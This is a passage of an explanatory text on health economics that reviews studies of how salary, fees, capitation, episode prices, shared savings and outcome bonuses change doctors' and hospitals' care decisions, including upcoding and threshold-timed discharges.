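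### Trainee paediatricians on salary or fees

In a trial published in 1987, Gerald Hickson and two colleagues randomly assigned American trainee paediatricians to a salary or fee-for-service. The trainees paid by fee-for-service had more patient visits than the salaried ones. The two groups saw similar numbers of patients, according to a summary of early trials by Healthcare Economist. The salaried trainees' patients had fewer well-child visits (check-ups for healthy children) and more emergency department visits.

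Two systematic reviews published by Cochrane interpret the extra check-ups differently. *Capitation, salary, fee-for-service and mixed systems of payment* (2000), by Gosden and colleagues, included four studies, of which only Hickson's had salaried doctors. The review reports that children whose doctors earned fees came closer to the recommended number of visits and had better continuity of care. *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings* (2021) treats a finding that fee-paid doctors saw more healthy patients as a possible sign of unnecessary care. Both could be right if fees led the trainees to see some children who had missed check-ups and to call others back too often.

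The emergency visits are a drawback of salary, since a child who sees her own doctor less often may end up in the emergency department, where care costs more. But families were more satisfied with their access to salaried doctors than to doctors paid by fee. Both groups of doctors were still in training, and established doctors who have to support a practice may respond more strongly to how they are paid.

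### Who pays for a referral

In *Prepayment with office-based physicians in publicly funded programs*, Davidson, Manheim and colleagues (1992) tested capitation on doctors who treated children insured by Medicaid. They randomly assigned the doctors to one of two new schemes. One paid twice the usual Medicaid fee for each visit, and the other paid capitation and made the doctors share the financial risk. Doctors in both schemes agreed to manage how much care the children used.

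After adjustment for differences between patients, children in the capitation group made 0.5 to 0.6 more visits to primary care doctors than those in regular Medicaid, and children whose doctors earned double fees made 0.8 to 0.9 more, according to Healthcare Economist. Regular Medicaid also paid a fee for each visit, but the fee was so low that doctors had little reason to encourage visits. The size of the fee therefore mattered as well as the method of payment. Children in the capitation group were less likely than those under fee-for-service to get the recommended number of visits, and their doctors sent fewer of them to specialists than doctors in any other group. Only the comparison between the two new schemes was randomised, so doctors in the regular programme may have differed in other ways.

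In Copenhagen, capitated GPs seem to have referred too many patients. Until October 1987, GPs in the city earned most of their income from capitation. They then moved to the system already used in the surrounding county, where GPs earned about half their income from capitation and half from fees. *Changing remuneration systems* (Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues, 1990) compared 71 city GPs with the 326 in the county. The table shows rates per 1,000 registered patients, with each group's rate in March 1987 set at 100.

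| | City, March 1988 | City, November 1988 | County, November 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations and repeat prescriptions | 111.7 | 104.2 | 104.0 |
| Diagnostic services with a new fee | 138.1 | 159.5 | 107.6 |
| Curative services with a new fee | 194.6 | 194.8 | 115.0 |

Over the same period, city GPs' referrals to specialists fell to 77.0 and their referrals to hospitals fell to 68.4. Under capitation, they had apparently been referring patients they could have treated themselves, since they did not pay the specialist's bill. Davidson's capitated doctors, who shared financial risk, referred fewer patients. Capitation can therefore raise or lower referrals, depending on what the fixed payment has to cover.

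Krasnik and colleagues suggested that the city GPs were aiming for a target income, partly because contacts with patients rose at first and then fell back. A target income does not easily explain why diagnostic services were still rising a year after the change. The sample is also a weakness, because only 130 of the city's 265 GPs agreed to take part, and they may have been unusually interested in the reform.

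The new fees had very different effects on different services. In *Introducing fees for services with professional uncertainty*, Flierman and Groenewegen tested whether fees had the most influence where GPs were least sure when a service was appropriate. If GPs agree on when to take a cervical smear, a GP who sees more women with the relevant complaints will take more smears. Flierman and Groenewegen therefore measured agreement on each service by how much of the variation in its use between GPs could be explained by their patients' diagnoses.

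Diagnoses explained 48 percent of the variation in cervical smears, which rose 5 percent more in the city than in the county after the reform. Diagnoses explained 1 percent of the variation in immobilising bandages, which rose 173 percent more in the city. Across 11 services, the rank correlation between agreement and the size of the increase was −0.65. This fits the models in which payment changes recommendations mostly in close cases.

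Some of the large percentages represent very few services. City GPs removed 0.17 warts per 1,000 patients a week before the reform and 0.44 afterwards. For a typical list of about 1,700 patients, that is a rise from about one wart every three or four weeks to three every four weeks. The diagnoses also date from after the reform, so GPs may have looked less certain because the fees had already led them to use some services on a wider range of patients. Flierman and Groenewegen assumed that a year was too short for this to happen.

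These findings don't show whether the extra services helped patients. Jensen (2009), in *Starve the Doctor*, used a Danish payment reform to study children's health and concluded that financial incentives for doctors improved prenatal care. If so, at least some of the care doctors had been leaving out was worthwhile.

### Hospital use under prepayment

Capitation should also discourage hospital admissions if doctors gain by avoiding them. Brian Hutchison and colleagues tested this in Ontario with 39 family doctors who moved from fees to capitation between 1985 and 1989 and could earn a bonus if their patients used hospitals less. Their patients' hospital use fell 12 percent, from 1,085 days per 1,000 patients a year three years before the change to 954 three years after it. It fell almost as much, from 1,085 to 956, among patients of similar doctors who stayed on fees, which suggests that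 capitation caused little of the fall.

*A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice* (Manning, Leibowitz and colleagues, 1984) found a much bigger difference in a large American experiment. Researchers randomly assigned 1,580 people to free care from either a fee-for-service doctor of their choice or the Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound, an HMO in Washington State. People assigned to the cooperative had about 40 percent fewer hospital admissions than the fee-for-service group, and their care cost about 25 percent less. They saw doctors outside hospital about as often and made more preventive visits. The cooperative's existing members used similar amounts of care to the people assigned to it, so its low costs did not come from attracting healthier people.

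In Ontario, family doctors' pay changed while the specialists and hospitals around them stayed the same, but in the American experiment patients moved to a different organisation with its own style of medicine. Luft and Greenlick (1996), in *The Contribution of Group and Staff Model HMOs to American Medicine*, list the cooperative among plans that employ doctors or work with a dedicated group of them. The fixed payment went to the plan, so the experiment measured the effect of prepaying a whole organisation. It can't show the effect of paying an individual doctor by capitation or moving her from fees to a salary.

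Ware, Brook and colleagues (1987), in *Health Outcomes for Adults in Prepaid and Fee-for-Service Systems of Care*, followed the health of adults in the same experiment. Belonging to the HMO did not harm people who were not poor. Low-income people who joined with health problems appeared worse off than similar people in fee-for-service care. Among children, Valdez, Ware and Manning (1989) found no difference between the two systems in total spending or in physiological measures such as eyesight. The savings therefore came from adults, and may have harmed the health of some who most needed care.

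### Back pain and missing records

Prepaid doctors also seem to order fewer tests. Patients with uncomplicated high blood pressure had 0.69 electrocardiograms a year in large fee-for-service groups and 0.45 in large prepaid groups (Epstein, Begg and McNeil, 1986). The fee-for-service doctors believed the test was very profitable. But the study covered only 27 doctors, who had not been randomly assigned to the two kinds of group.

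*Financial Incentives and Physician Treatment Decisions* (Ding and Liu, 2021) uses insurance claims from 2003 to 2006 for 61,369 episodes of lower back pain among working-age Americans. In 8,133 of these, the primary care doctor received capitation payments. Doctors have a lot of discretion in treating back pain because experts disagree about how to treat it and scans often bring little benefit.

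The medical care in an episode cost $421 at standard prices for capitated patients, 28 percent less than the $584 for the others. Much of this gap arose because the capitated patients were younger and healthier. For example, 19 percent of them had high blood pressure, compared with 27 percent of the others. The gap shrank to 12.2 percent after Ding and Liu adjusted for the patients' health, their insurance plans and the doctor they saw.

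The reduction was largest for diagnostic tests, at almost 30 percent. Therapy fell by about 15 percent and drugs by 14.5 percent, but there was no clear change in surgery. Over the next four years, capitated patients were no more likely than others to have another episode of back pain. Ding and Liu conclude that capitation reduced unnecessary care without harming patients, though they had no data on pain or disability.

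Doctors did not clearly treat their capitated patients differently from their other patients. When Ding and Liu compared the two groups under the same doctor in the same year, treatment intensity differed by 4.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from doctors who treated everyone less intensively in years when they had capitated patients. This looks more like a change in habits than deliberate decisions to shortchange particular patients. By contrast, when Cabral and colleagues studied an American fee increase for poorer patients, they found that only the patients covered by the increase received more visits. One possible reason for the difference is that a GP may not know which of her patients' plans pay by capitation.

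Another problem is that capitated doctors may record less, because they have less reason to file a claim for a service that earns them no fee. Ding and Liu replaced the unreliable prices on capitated claims with average prices, but this does not account for services that nobody recorded. The fall in drug use is harder to explain this way, because pharmacies usually file those claims. However, the drug estimate does not adjust for which doctor the patient saw.

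Missing records could also hide harm. Ding and Liu counted a relapse when a later claim included a diagnosis of back pain. If a capitated doctor sees the patient again and files no claim, the patient appears to have recovered. The Copenhagen study largely avoided this problem for the city's GPs, because they filled in the researchers' forms before and after the fees began.

### What the null results and reviews add

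Some large comparisons find no significant effect of payment method. Conrad, Maynard and colleagues, in *Primary care physician compensation method in medical groups*, linked 865 primary care doctors in Washington State to 200,931 adult patients. How a doctor was paid was not significantly related to the patients' visits, days in hospital or total costs in 1994. The patients' age, sex and insurance benefits mattered much more.

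One explanation is that a doctor's personal pay matters less than the finances of the group she works for. The doctors belonged to medical groups that had contracts with managed-care plans, and many such groups carried financial risk for their patients' care. A group that loses money on hospital stays can press all its doctors, whether salaried or paid by fee, to avoid them. The study was also not randomised, so differences between the doctors who chose each kind of job may have hidden an effect of payment method.

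Ghana's national insurance scheme introduced capitation in the Ashanti region. *Effects of capitation payment on utilization and claims expenditure* reports that outpatient visits there fell relative to other regions. The cost of claims also seemed to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. A later comparison, *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes, healthcare utilization, and referrals*, found that patients in the capitated area made about 1.6 fewer visits than patients in an area where providers received a fixed price per case. The difference was larger at private facilities, which had more to gain from extra visits when the scheme paid for each service. These studies can't show whether clinics had stopped encouraging unnecessary visits or had started turning sick people away.

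Cochrane's 2021 review included 27 studies published up to March 2019, 12 of them randomised trials. The evidence comparing fee-for-service with salary or capitation was of very low certainty, so the effects on the number of visits, patients' health and drug costs are uncertain. The review found low-certainty evidence that adding fees to another payment method increases the quantity of care, by an estimated 37 percent. The evidence on the size of fees was more certain, and children were probably about 25 percent more likely to be immunised when the doctor's fee was higher.

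Payment may still have an effect, but certainty is very low because the few suitable studies were too small, too different or too open to bias to settle the matter. According to the review, many reforms brought extra money along with a new payment method, so a reform that changes only the method might have different results. The amount paid can matter a great deal, as Davidson's double fees show.

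Researchers now have fewer chances to compare pure schemes. *International developments in revenues and incomes of general practitioners* found that by 2010 none of the eight European countries it covered still paid GPs by a single method. In Ontario, almost all doctors worked for fees before 2000. According to *Proportion of Female Physicians in a Specialty and Median Annual Payments*, fees now account for about 46 percent of payments to family doctors there and 81 percent to other specialists.

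### Fees and capitation in the laboratory

Researchers can still compare pure schemes in a laboratory, where they can also measure whether doctors knowingly give patients the wrong amount of care, which claims data don't show. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked 42 medical students in Bonn to act as doctors. Each student chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. A screen showed how much each choice would earn the student and benefit the patient, so the student always knew which quantity was best for the patient.

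Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues converted the imaginary patients' benefits into money and sent it to a charity that treats eye disease, so a student who chose badly for an imaginary patient reduced the donation for real ones. The donation totaled €273.68, enough for about nine cataract operations.

Twenty students worked under fee-for-service and 22 under capitation. The capitated students received 12 units of laboratory money per patient, each worth 5 cents, and paid the cost of the services themselves. For q services, a student's profit was

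12 − q²/10

A student who provided no services kept all 12 units as profit. Providing the best quantity of care left a profit of 11.1 for a patient with low needs, who required three services, and 7.1 for a patient with high needs, who required seven. Each further service also cost more than the one before, so students had most to gain by leaving out care for the sickest patients.

| Patient's needs | Best number of services | Average under fees | Average under capitation | Benefit lost under fees | Benefit lost under capitation |
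|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| Medium | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| High | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Students provided 33 percent fewer services under capitation than under fees. Fees led them to overtreat patients with low and medium needs, and capitation led them to undertreat those with medium and high needs. Averaged over all patients, the lost benefit was similar, about 10 percent under fees and 13 percent under capitation. The difference in lost benefit between the two schemes was statistically significant only for patients with low needs.

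The students also cared about the patients. Only 8 percent of their choices were the most profitable available, and two students on fees and four on capitation always chose the quantity of care that was best for the patient. Most of the others gave up some money for the patients' sake. The obstetrician in Gruber and Owings's model similarly weighs income against conscience.

Real doctors rarely know the best treatment so exactly, and they have far more at stake than these students, who earned around €7 each. The imaginary patients also accepted whatever treatment they were given, so the students never had to persuade them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that payment can lead people to depart from what they know is best for a patient, but it doesn't measure how often doctors do so in practice. The results resemble those of the American experiment with prepaid care, in which people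 who were both poor and ill seemed to lose the most.

### Whether salaried doctors give better advice

The laboratory experiment had no salaried group, and Hickson's small trial is the only randomised comparison of salary with fees described here. Other evidence suggests that salaried doctors pay less attention to fees. In Alexander's study of caesareans, for instance, a wider fee gap had almost no effect in counties with hospitals that pay doctors a salary. But a doctor who ignores fees can still give poor advice, for example by putting off a tedious examination or referring a difficult patient to someone else.

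Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe a Norwegian study by Rune Sørensen and Jostein Grytten in which fee-paid primary care doctors had more consultations than salaried ones and referred fewer patients. The study took into account that different kinds of doctors may choose each form of pay. Salaried doctors may have had fewer consultations partly because they passed more work on to specialists.

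But counting visits can exaggerate the difference. *Efficiency of Ontario primary care physicians across payment models* notes that fee-paid doctors may shorten consultations and deal with one problem at a time. A salaried doctor who discusses a patient's knee, blood pressure and sleep in half an hour records one visit, while a fee-paid doctor might record three. When Quebec offered doctors a basic wage with reduced fees, they provided fewer services but spent longer on each, according to another study that Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite. The extra time may have improved the advice, or the doctors may have worked more slowly.

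To show that salaried doctors advise better, a study would have to find that they leave out unnecessary care but still provide the care patients need. Hickson's study did not find this, because the salaried trainees' patients fell further behind on recommended check-ups. A salary also doesn't make a doctor neutral if her employer profits from her decisions. For example, mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans at the Californian HMO that Johnson and Rehavi studied, which paid nearly all its doctors a salary but lost money on the operation.

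## Fixed payment per episode and shared savings

An episode payment works like capitation for a single illness, because the provider receives a fixed price and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. But a hospital paid per episode receives a new payment for every admission, whereas a practice under capitation gets no more money when a registered patient falls ill.

The best-known prices of this kind are based on diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which sort hospital patients into categories with similar expected costs. Medicare adopted them for ordinary hospitals in the 1980s. In 2014 it paid a standard $30,480 for a patient with a respiratory disease who needed a ventilator for more than four days (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017, *Strategic Patient Discharge*).

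A hospital paid a fixed price per episode can keep more of it by leaving out tests or sending the patient home sooner, which is what the payer wants if the patient didn't need the extra care. The hospital can also gain by recording a better-paid diagnosis, admitting patients who are cheap to treat, or leaving some of the care to another provider whom the payer pays separately. Even when a hospital cuts waste, the payer saves nothing until it lowers the price.

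### An anaemia drug in the price of dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed usually go to a dialysis clinic three times a week to have their blood cleaned by a machine. Nearly all of them have anaemia, because healthy kidneys produce a hormone that the body needs to make red blood cells. Clinics replace the hormone with an injected drug, epoetin alfa (EPO).

Until 2011, Medicare paid clinics about $128 for each dialysis session and a separate amount for EPO, which in the later years was about $9.50 per 1,000 units. A patient who received a roughly average 50,000 units in a month brought in about $475 on top of the payments for the sessions. In 2005, the drug accounted for up to 40 percent of the profits of DaVita, the largest chain of clinics. In January 2011, Medicare began paying about $230 per session for dialysis and injected drugs together, so clinics received nothing extra for giving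 EPO and had to cover its cost from the fixed payment.

Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring Clinical Effectiveness in Practice* that the average monthly dose of EPO fell by 49.4 percent from its peak. The fall began in mid-2010, around the time Medicare announced the final payment rules. Trials published in 1998 and 2006 had already found more deaths and heart problems among patients who received enough EPO to bring their blood counts up to normal, and the US drug regulator issued a warning in March 2007, but clinics hardly changed their doses. If clinics had kept doses high only because they believed they helped patients, a new payment rule should not have changed their practice so quickly.

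Eliason and colleagues found that the average monthly dose was 17,000 units lower after January 2011 than before, allowing for differences between patients and between clinics. When they followed the same patients over time, the drop was only about 5,700 units a month, or just under 10 percent.

The study used differences in altitude to test whether the lost doses affected patients' health. Comparing patients who got more EPO with patients who got less would be misleading, because doctors give more to those with worse anaemia. Dialysis patients who live at higher altitudes have milder anaemia and need less of the drug, so clinics at low altitude gave larger doses when Medicare paid for each one, and cut them by more when it stopped. If health also changed more at low altitude after 2011, EPO is a likely cause.

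The table shows the simple before-and-after changes next to the altitude method's estimates of the effects of a 9.6 percent cut in EPO. Those estimates come from an earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes* (2022).

| Outcome | Change after the reform | Estimated effect of 9.6% less EPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays for heart problems | −6.9% | −3.5% |
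| Deaths | −4.8% | −4.2% |
| Blood transfusions | +21.5% | +13.0% |

Clinics had apparently been giving some patients harmful amounts of EPO. But anaemia became harder to control, and more patients needed transfusions. Most of these took place in hospitals, and Medicare paid for them separately, so a clinic that used too little EPO saved the cost of the drug without paying for the transfusion.

Clinics cut EPO doses by 26.1 percent for the patients who benefited least from the drug and by 17.9 percent for those who benefited most. The patients who benefited least had 21.6 percent fewer hospital stays for heart problems and no more transfusions than before. Among those who benefited most, transfusions and deaths rose slightly.

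In June 2011 the regulator told doctors to give no more EPO than a patient needed to avoid a transfusion. That advice may have added to the fall in doses, though the fall had begun a year earlier. This is less of a problem for the health estimates, which depend on how much doses fell, not why. But those estimates are reliable only if nothing else changed differently at high and low altitude. The new price also covered 21 other drugs, some of them for anaemia, but Eliason and colleagues found no difference by altitude in how other care changed. They also cite a 2016 study that followed trends over time and found no significant change in deaths, so the fall in mortality is less certain than the fall in doses.

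### Better-paid diagnoses

A dialysis session is easy to classify, but many hospital patients could plausibly belong in more than one DRG. Suppose a payer offers $5,000 for pneumonia and $7,000 for pneumonia with complications. A hospital that finds a complication in the patient's notes and adds it to the claim earns $2,000 more for the same care.

In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) studied a 1988 reform that greatly changed the prices for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Until then, Medicare paid hospitals a higher price for many conditions if the patient was over 69 or had complications. The reform dropped the age rule, which widened the gap between the higher and lower prices. Hospitals then received the higher price for an older patient only if they recorded a complication.

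Hospitals responded mainly by upcoding, and for-profit hospitals did so most. Some of the newly recorded complications were no doubt real, since hospitals previously had little reason to list them for older patients. But better record-keeping doesn't explain why hospitals moved patients into the categories whose prices had risen most.

Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the conditions whose prices had gone up, or treated them more intensively. The result on treatment intensity is expected, because a higher price per stay doesn't make another test more profitable. The result on admissions is more surprising, since each extra admission had become more profitable. Changing a code may be easier than finding another patient. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, a summary of the study, notes that upcoding doesn't affect patients'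 health but costs Medicare more.

### Discharge on the "magic day"

DRG prices also gave hospitals a reason to split one illness into two episodes. An ordinary hospital often loses money on a patient who stays for weeks. If it transfers her to a long-term care hospital, it can use the bed for a new patient and receive another payment, and the second hospital is paid too. For the ventilator patients mentioned above, the long-term care hospital's full price in 2014 was $80,098.

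Medicare tried to discourage needless transfers by making the full payment only after a minimum stay, set at five-sixths of the typical stay for the DRG. According to Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, the hospital earns an average of about $1,300 a day before the patient reaches that minimum. The total payment for the stay jumps by about $13,500 on average on the day the patient reaches it, and does not rise after that.

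The jump is larger for ventilator patients, whose threshold was day 29 between 2005 and 2010. Eliason and colleagues calculate that a hospital lost an average of $1,406 on a patient who left the day before the threshold but made $28,328 on one who left the day after. By about day 45, the cost of further care had used up the profit. People in the industry called the threshold the "magic day".

Across all conditions, 6.8 percent of patients left in the three days before the threshold and 25.7 percent in the three days beginning when they crossed it. For ventilator patients, the cluster of discharges near the threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though Medicare bases the threshold on typical stays. There was no cluster in 2002, before the payment jump existed. When Medicare moved the threshold from day 30 in 2004 to day 27 in 2013, the cluster moved with it. Hospitals sent 6.1 times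 as many patients home on the threshold day as on the day before, but deaths were equally common on both days.

Ownership also mattered. For-profit hospitals discharged 9.2 times as many ventilator patients on the magic day as on the day before, compared with 4.6 times as many at non-profit hospitals. When one of the two largest chains bought a hospital, the hospital's ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.1. A Medicare inspector found that a hospital in Kansas had kept a patient against the wishes of her doctor and family after calculating that it would lose $3,853.52 by discharging her.

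Keeping patients in hospital exposes them to infections, and discharging them because payment has stopped may cut short care they need. Einav and colleagues found no sign of extra deaths from either, even though 30 percent of these patients die within 90 days of admission. They could not rule out harm to particular groups or nonfatal harm. In *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (2023), the same three economists estimate that most of the patients would otherwise have gone to cheaper nursing facilities and been no worse off. Medicare could save about $4.6 billion a year by not paying for these hospitals.

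A less drastic reform would remove the jump. Eliason and colleagues estimate that hospitals would discharge patients about a week earlier if they had no financial reason to wait for the threshold. In their model, if Medicare returned to the older kind of payment and paid hospitals their costs plus 5 percent, the cluster would disappear, but patients would stay even longer than they do now because every day would earn a profit.

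### Healthier patients in New Jersey

Medicare pays American hospitals by DRG but pays most of the doctors who work there for each service, so extra services raise the doctors' income and reduce the hospital's profit. Federal law generally forbids hospitals from paying doctors to limit care. In 2009 Medicare made an exception for twelve hospitals in New Jersey, allowing them to pay doctors bonuses for lowering hospital costs.

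The scheme sorted patients by diagnosis and severity and set a maximum bonus for each type. Doctors received a larger share of the maximum the further the cost of treating a patient fell below past levels for that type. In Alexander's sample, the maximum averaged $444 for patients who did not have surgery and $702 for those who did. The maximum was higher for patient types whose costs had varied widely, because the designers took this variation as a sign of waste. But costs also vary when some patients are much sicker than others, and a doctor who can tell which patients are sicker can earn the bonus without changing anyone's treatment.

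Alexander (2017), in *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, compared patients admitted by the same doctors to hospitals with and without bonuses. The average doctor worked at two hospitals and could often choose where to admit a patient. After the bonuses began, non-surgical patients at the participating hospitals had fewer serious illnesses on record from earlier visits, even within the same diagnosis and severity group. Doctors were sending healthier patients there and, it seems, admitting some who would previously have gone home. For patients of similar health, the bonuses did not reduce costs, length of stay or the use of scans.

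An official evaluation had nevertheless reported savings of 8 percent per admission, and Medicare approved a larger scheme with 23 hospitals. The evaluation had compared costs only at the participating hospitals, before and after the bonuses began. Alexander reproduced the apparent saving and showed that it disappeared in a more careful comparison. The measured change in patients' health was small, about 0.09 points on an index that averaged 2.67, so patient selection may not account for the whole 8 percent. But selection could be greater than the index shows, because doctors know things about their patients that it leaves out. Hospital costs may also have been changing for other reasons.

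### A randomised trial with hips and knees

Medicare avoided this problem in 2016 by choosing at random where to test an episode price for hip and knee replacements. Hospitals in 67 metropolitan areas had to take part, while those in 104 others kept their existing payment arrangements. The price covered the operation and nearly all care for 90 days after discharge. Medicare still paid every provider its usual fees during the year, then compared the total with the episode price. Within limits, it paid the hospital the difference if the total was lower and, in later years, charged the hospital if the total was higher.

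Medicare already paid hospitals a fixed DRG price for the stay itself, so the new incentive applied mainly to care after discharge. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) report in *Voluntary Regulation* that claims fell by $790 per patient, or about 3 percent. Most of the saving was on stays in nursing facilities and similar institutions. In the comparison areas, 31.3 percent of patients went to one, and the episode price lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points. More patients went straight home without a visiting nurse.

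Complications, emergency visits and readmissions did not clearly change, although one of three analyses found that complications rose by 0.2 percentage points, from 1.1 percent. Hospitals did not start choosing healthier patients. Surveys found that patients recovered about as well under either kind of payment. The trial is therefore good evidence that many patients had been going to nursing facilities without much benefit. But Medicare did not spend less, because it had set the price close to what it would have paid anyway, and the hospitals kept the savings.

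In 2018, Medicare made the scheme voluntary in about half of the areas, and only 73 of the 279 hospitals there stayed. Suppose the price is $26,500. A hospital whose patients already cost $25,000 each earns $1,500 per patient without changing anything. A hospital whose patients cost $28,000 each would lose money even if it cut $800 from every bill, so it leaves, even though it may have had more waste to cut.

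The real hospitals behaved much like this. Before the trial, patients at the hospitals that later stayed cost about $1,600 less than patients at those that left. The hospitals that stayed also reduced claims by slightly more during the compulsory years, $791 against $665, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Einav and colleagues still estimate that the voluntary scheme was modestly better for society than the old fees, although it paid some hospitals for nothing. Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, in *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs*, studied another voluntary Medicare scheme for surgery and found no sign that the hospitals with the most room to improve were more likely to join.

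### Shared savings

In Medicare's main shared savings programme, which began in 2012, doctors, sometimes with hospitals, form accountable care organisations that are responsible for the total cost of their patients' care over a year. If spending falls below a target, the organisation keeps part of the difference. Because the target covers nearly all care, an organisation can't save money by shifting costs to another provider, as the dialysis clinics did with transfusions.

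The organisation's financial incentive to prevent admissions depends heavily on who belongs to it. Suppose that better care for a patient with heart failure prevents an admission for which Medicare would have paid $10,000, and that the organisation keeps half of the saving. A group of doctors that owns no hospital gains $5,000. An organisation that includes the hospital also gains $5,000 but loses the $10,000 payment. Preventing the admission may cut the hospital's costs by only $3,000 in the short run, leaving the organisation $2,000 worse off.

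The measured savings fit this pattern. In a 2018 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael McWilliams and colleagues compared patients of these organisations with other patients nearby. By 2015, spending had fallen by 4.9 percent at physician groups that joined in 2012 and by 1.6 percent at those that joined in 2014. It fell less at organisations that included hospitals, where Medicare's bonuses cancelled out the savings.

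Medicare's own figures are larger. For 2024 it reported net savings of $2.4 billion, after paying the organisations about $4.1 billion. But these figures compare spending with the targets, and a target is only a rough estimate of what spending would have been without the programme. Participation is voluntary, so organisations with generous targets have the most reason to join, like the hospitals that kept the joint-replacement price. Lowering an organisation's target to reflect its past savings would limit windfalls from generous targets, but it would also make saving less attractive, because savings this year would lower next year's target.

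### Compulsory episodes and shared budgets

Medicare returned to compulsory episode prices in January 2026 with the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), which requires more than 700 hospitals in selected areas to take part for five years. The model covers joint replacement, hip fracture surgery, spinal fusion, coronary bypass and major bowel surgery. Hospitals are responsible for the cost of the operation and the 30 days after discharge, though many face no penalty for overspending in the first year.

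Hospitals can't opt out, so those with expensive patients have to stay. Hospitals can still prefer healthier patients, and the shorter period gives them less reason to prevent problems that appear after a month. Spinal fusion is more worrying than a broken hip because surgeons have much more discretion over whether to operate. An episode price discourages waste within each operation but not unnecessary operations. The first year's results are not yet available.

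China has gone further by telling every region to start paying hospitals per case by the end of 2024, using either DRGs or a local system called the diagnosis-intervention packet. After the government's earlier ban on drug mark-ups, hospitals used other services to make up the lost income, which is harder to do when they are paid one price for the whole stay.

Many regions also limit total spending. In the packet system, each case earns the hospital points, and the insurer sets the value of a point by dividing the region's annual budget by the total points its hospitals earn. With a budget of 100 million yuan and 10 million points, a point is worth 10 yuan. If every hospital admits 10 percent more patients, a point falls to about 9.09 yuan, and the hospitals do more work for the same total payment. But a single small hospital that admits 10 percent more patients barely changes the value of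 a point, so it earns nearly 10 percent more at the other hospitals' expense.

The budget therefore protects the insurer, but each hospital still has a reason to admit patients who could have stayed at home. Points depend on the treatment as well as the diagnosis. A patient who has an operation usually earns the hospital more points than one with the same disease who takes tablets, so the hospital may still profit when a surgeon recommends the operation.

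## Bonuses and penalties for measured results

A payer could try to avoid inducement by paying for health outcomes. If a surgeon were paid for how well her patients' knees worked instead of for each operation, she would earn the most by recommending the treatment most likely to work, and nobody would have to check her advice.

To pay a surgeon a bonus for a good knee, the payer would have to recognise a good knee and know what she had contributed to it. A knee can get better on its own, which would earn her a bonus for nothing. It can also get worse because the patient never did the exercises. An artificial joint may fail fifteen years after the operation, long after the bonus was due. A pain score also wouldn't show whether the patient could climb stairs again. Payers therefore usually reward things they can measure within a year or so, such as blood pressure or a return to hospital within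 30 days.

### How large a bonus should be

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model to show how luck limits the best bonus. In its simplest form, a doctor's effort e adds e dollars to the value of her patients' health. The payer sees only e plus luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². The doctor receives a fixed sum plus b dollars for each dollar of measured health. Her effort is as unpleasant to her as losing ½ce² dollars, where c measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. The parameter r measures how much she dislikes risk.

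She works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earns, which happens when ce = b, so her effort is b/c. Because luck makes her pay uncertain, the bonus also costs her ½rb²σ², the amount she would give up to have a certain income instead. The value of the extra health, minus both costs, is

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²σ²

This is largest when

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

Suppose c and r are both 0.1, money is measured in thousands of dollars, and luck has a standard deviation of $10,000, so σ² is 100. Then rcσ² = 1, and the best bonus is 50 cents for each dollar of measured health. The table shows how the best bonus changes with the amount of luck.

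| Standard deviation of luck | Best bonus per dollar of measured health | Health added by her effort |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $10,000 |
| $5,000 | $0.80 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $0.20 | $2,000 |

In the third row, paying her a full dollar per dollar of health would lead her to produce $10,000 of health, but the effort would cost her $5,000 and the risk another $5,000, leaving no net benefit.

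Averaging over many patients reduces the effect of luck, but one doctor or a small hospital may have too few. If one patient in five is readmitted on average, the standard deviation of a hospital's readmission rate from chance alone is 8 percentage points with 25 patients and 1.3 points with 1,000.

Holmstrom and Milgrom add that manipulation, like luck, can limit how large the bonus should be. If a doctor can put effort into making the measure look better, a larger bonus also encourages more of that wasted effort.

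### When the bonus covers only part of the job

The model's best-known result is that when people have several tasks, rewarding the measured ones can draw effort away from the others. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking because the test doesn't measure them. Similarly, a family doctor who is rewarded for controlling patients' blood pressure might spend less time listening to their other worries.

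Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to patients of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ do the same job as c, one for each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If the doctor would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, the best bonus on the measured task is

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

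For the doctor in the third row of the table, with both tasks equally valuable and equally tiring, the best bonus is still 50 cents if the tasks don't affect each other. If they compete for her time (C₁₂ = 0.05), the best bonus falls to 29 cents. If listening is also worth twice as much to patients as blood pressure control, it falls to zero. If doing one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.05) and both are equally valuable, the best bonus is 86 cents.

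In the extreme case, the doctor finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task she does, so any bonus leads her to spend all her time on the measured task. If patients also need some of the unmeasured work, the best contract is fixed pay, even if the measure is perfectly accurate and she doesn't mind risk.

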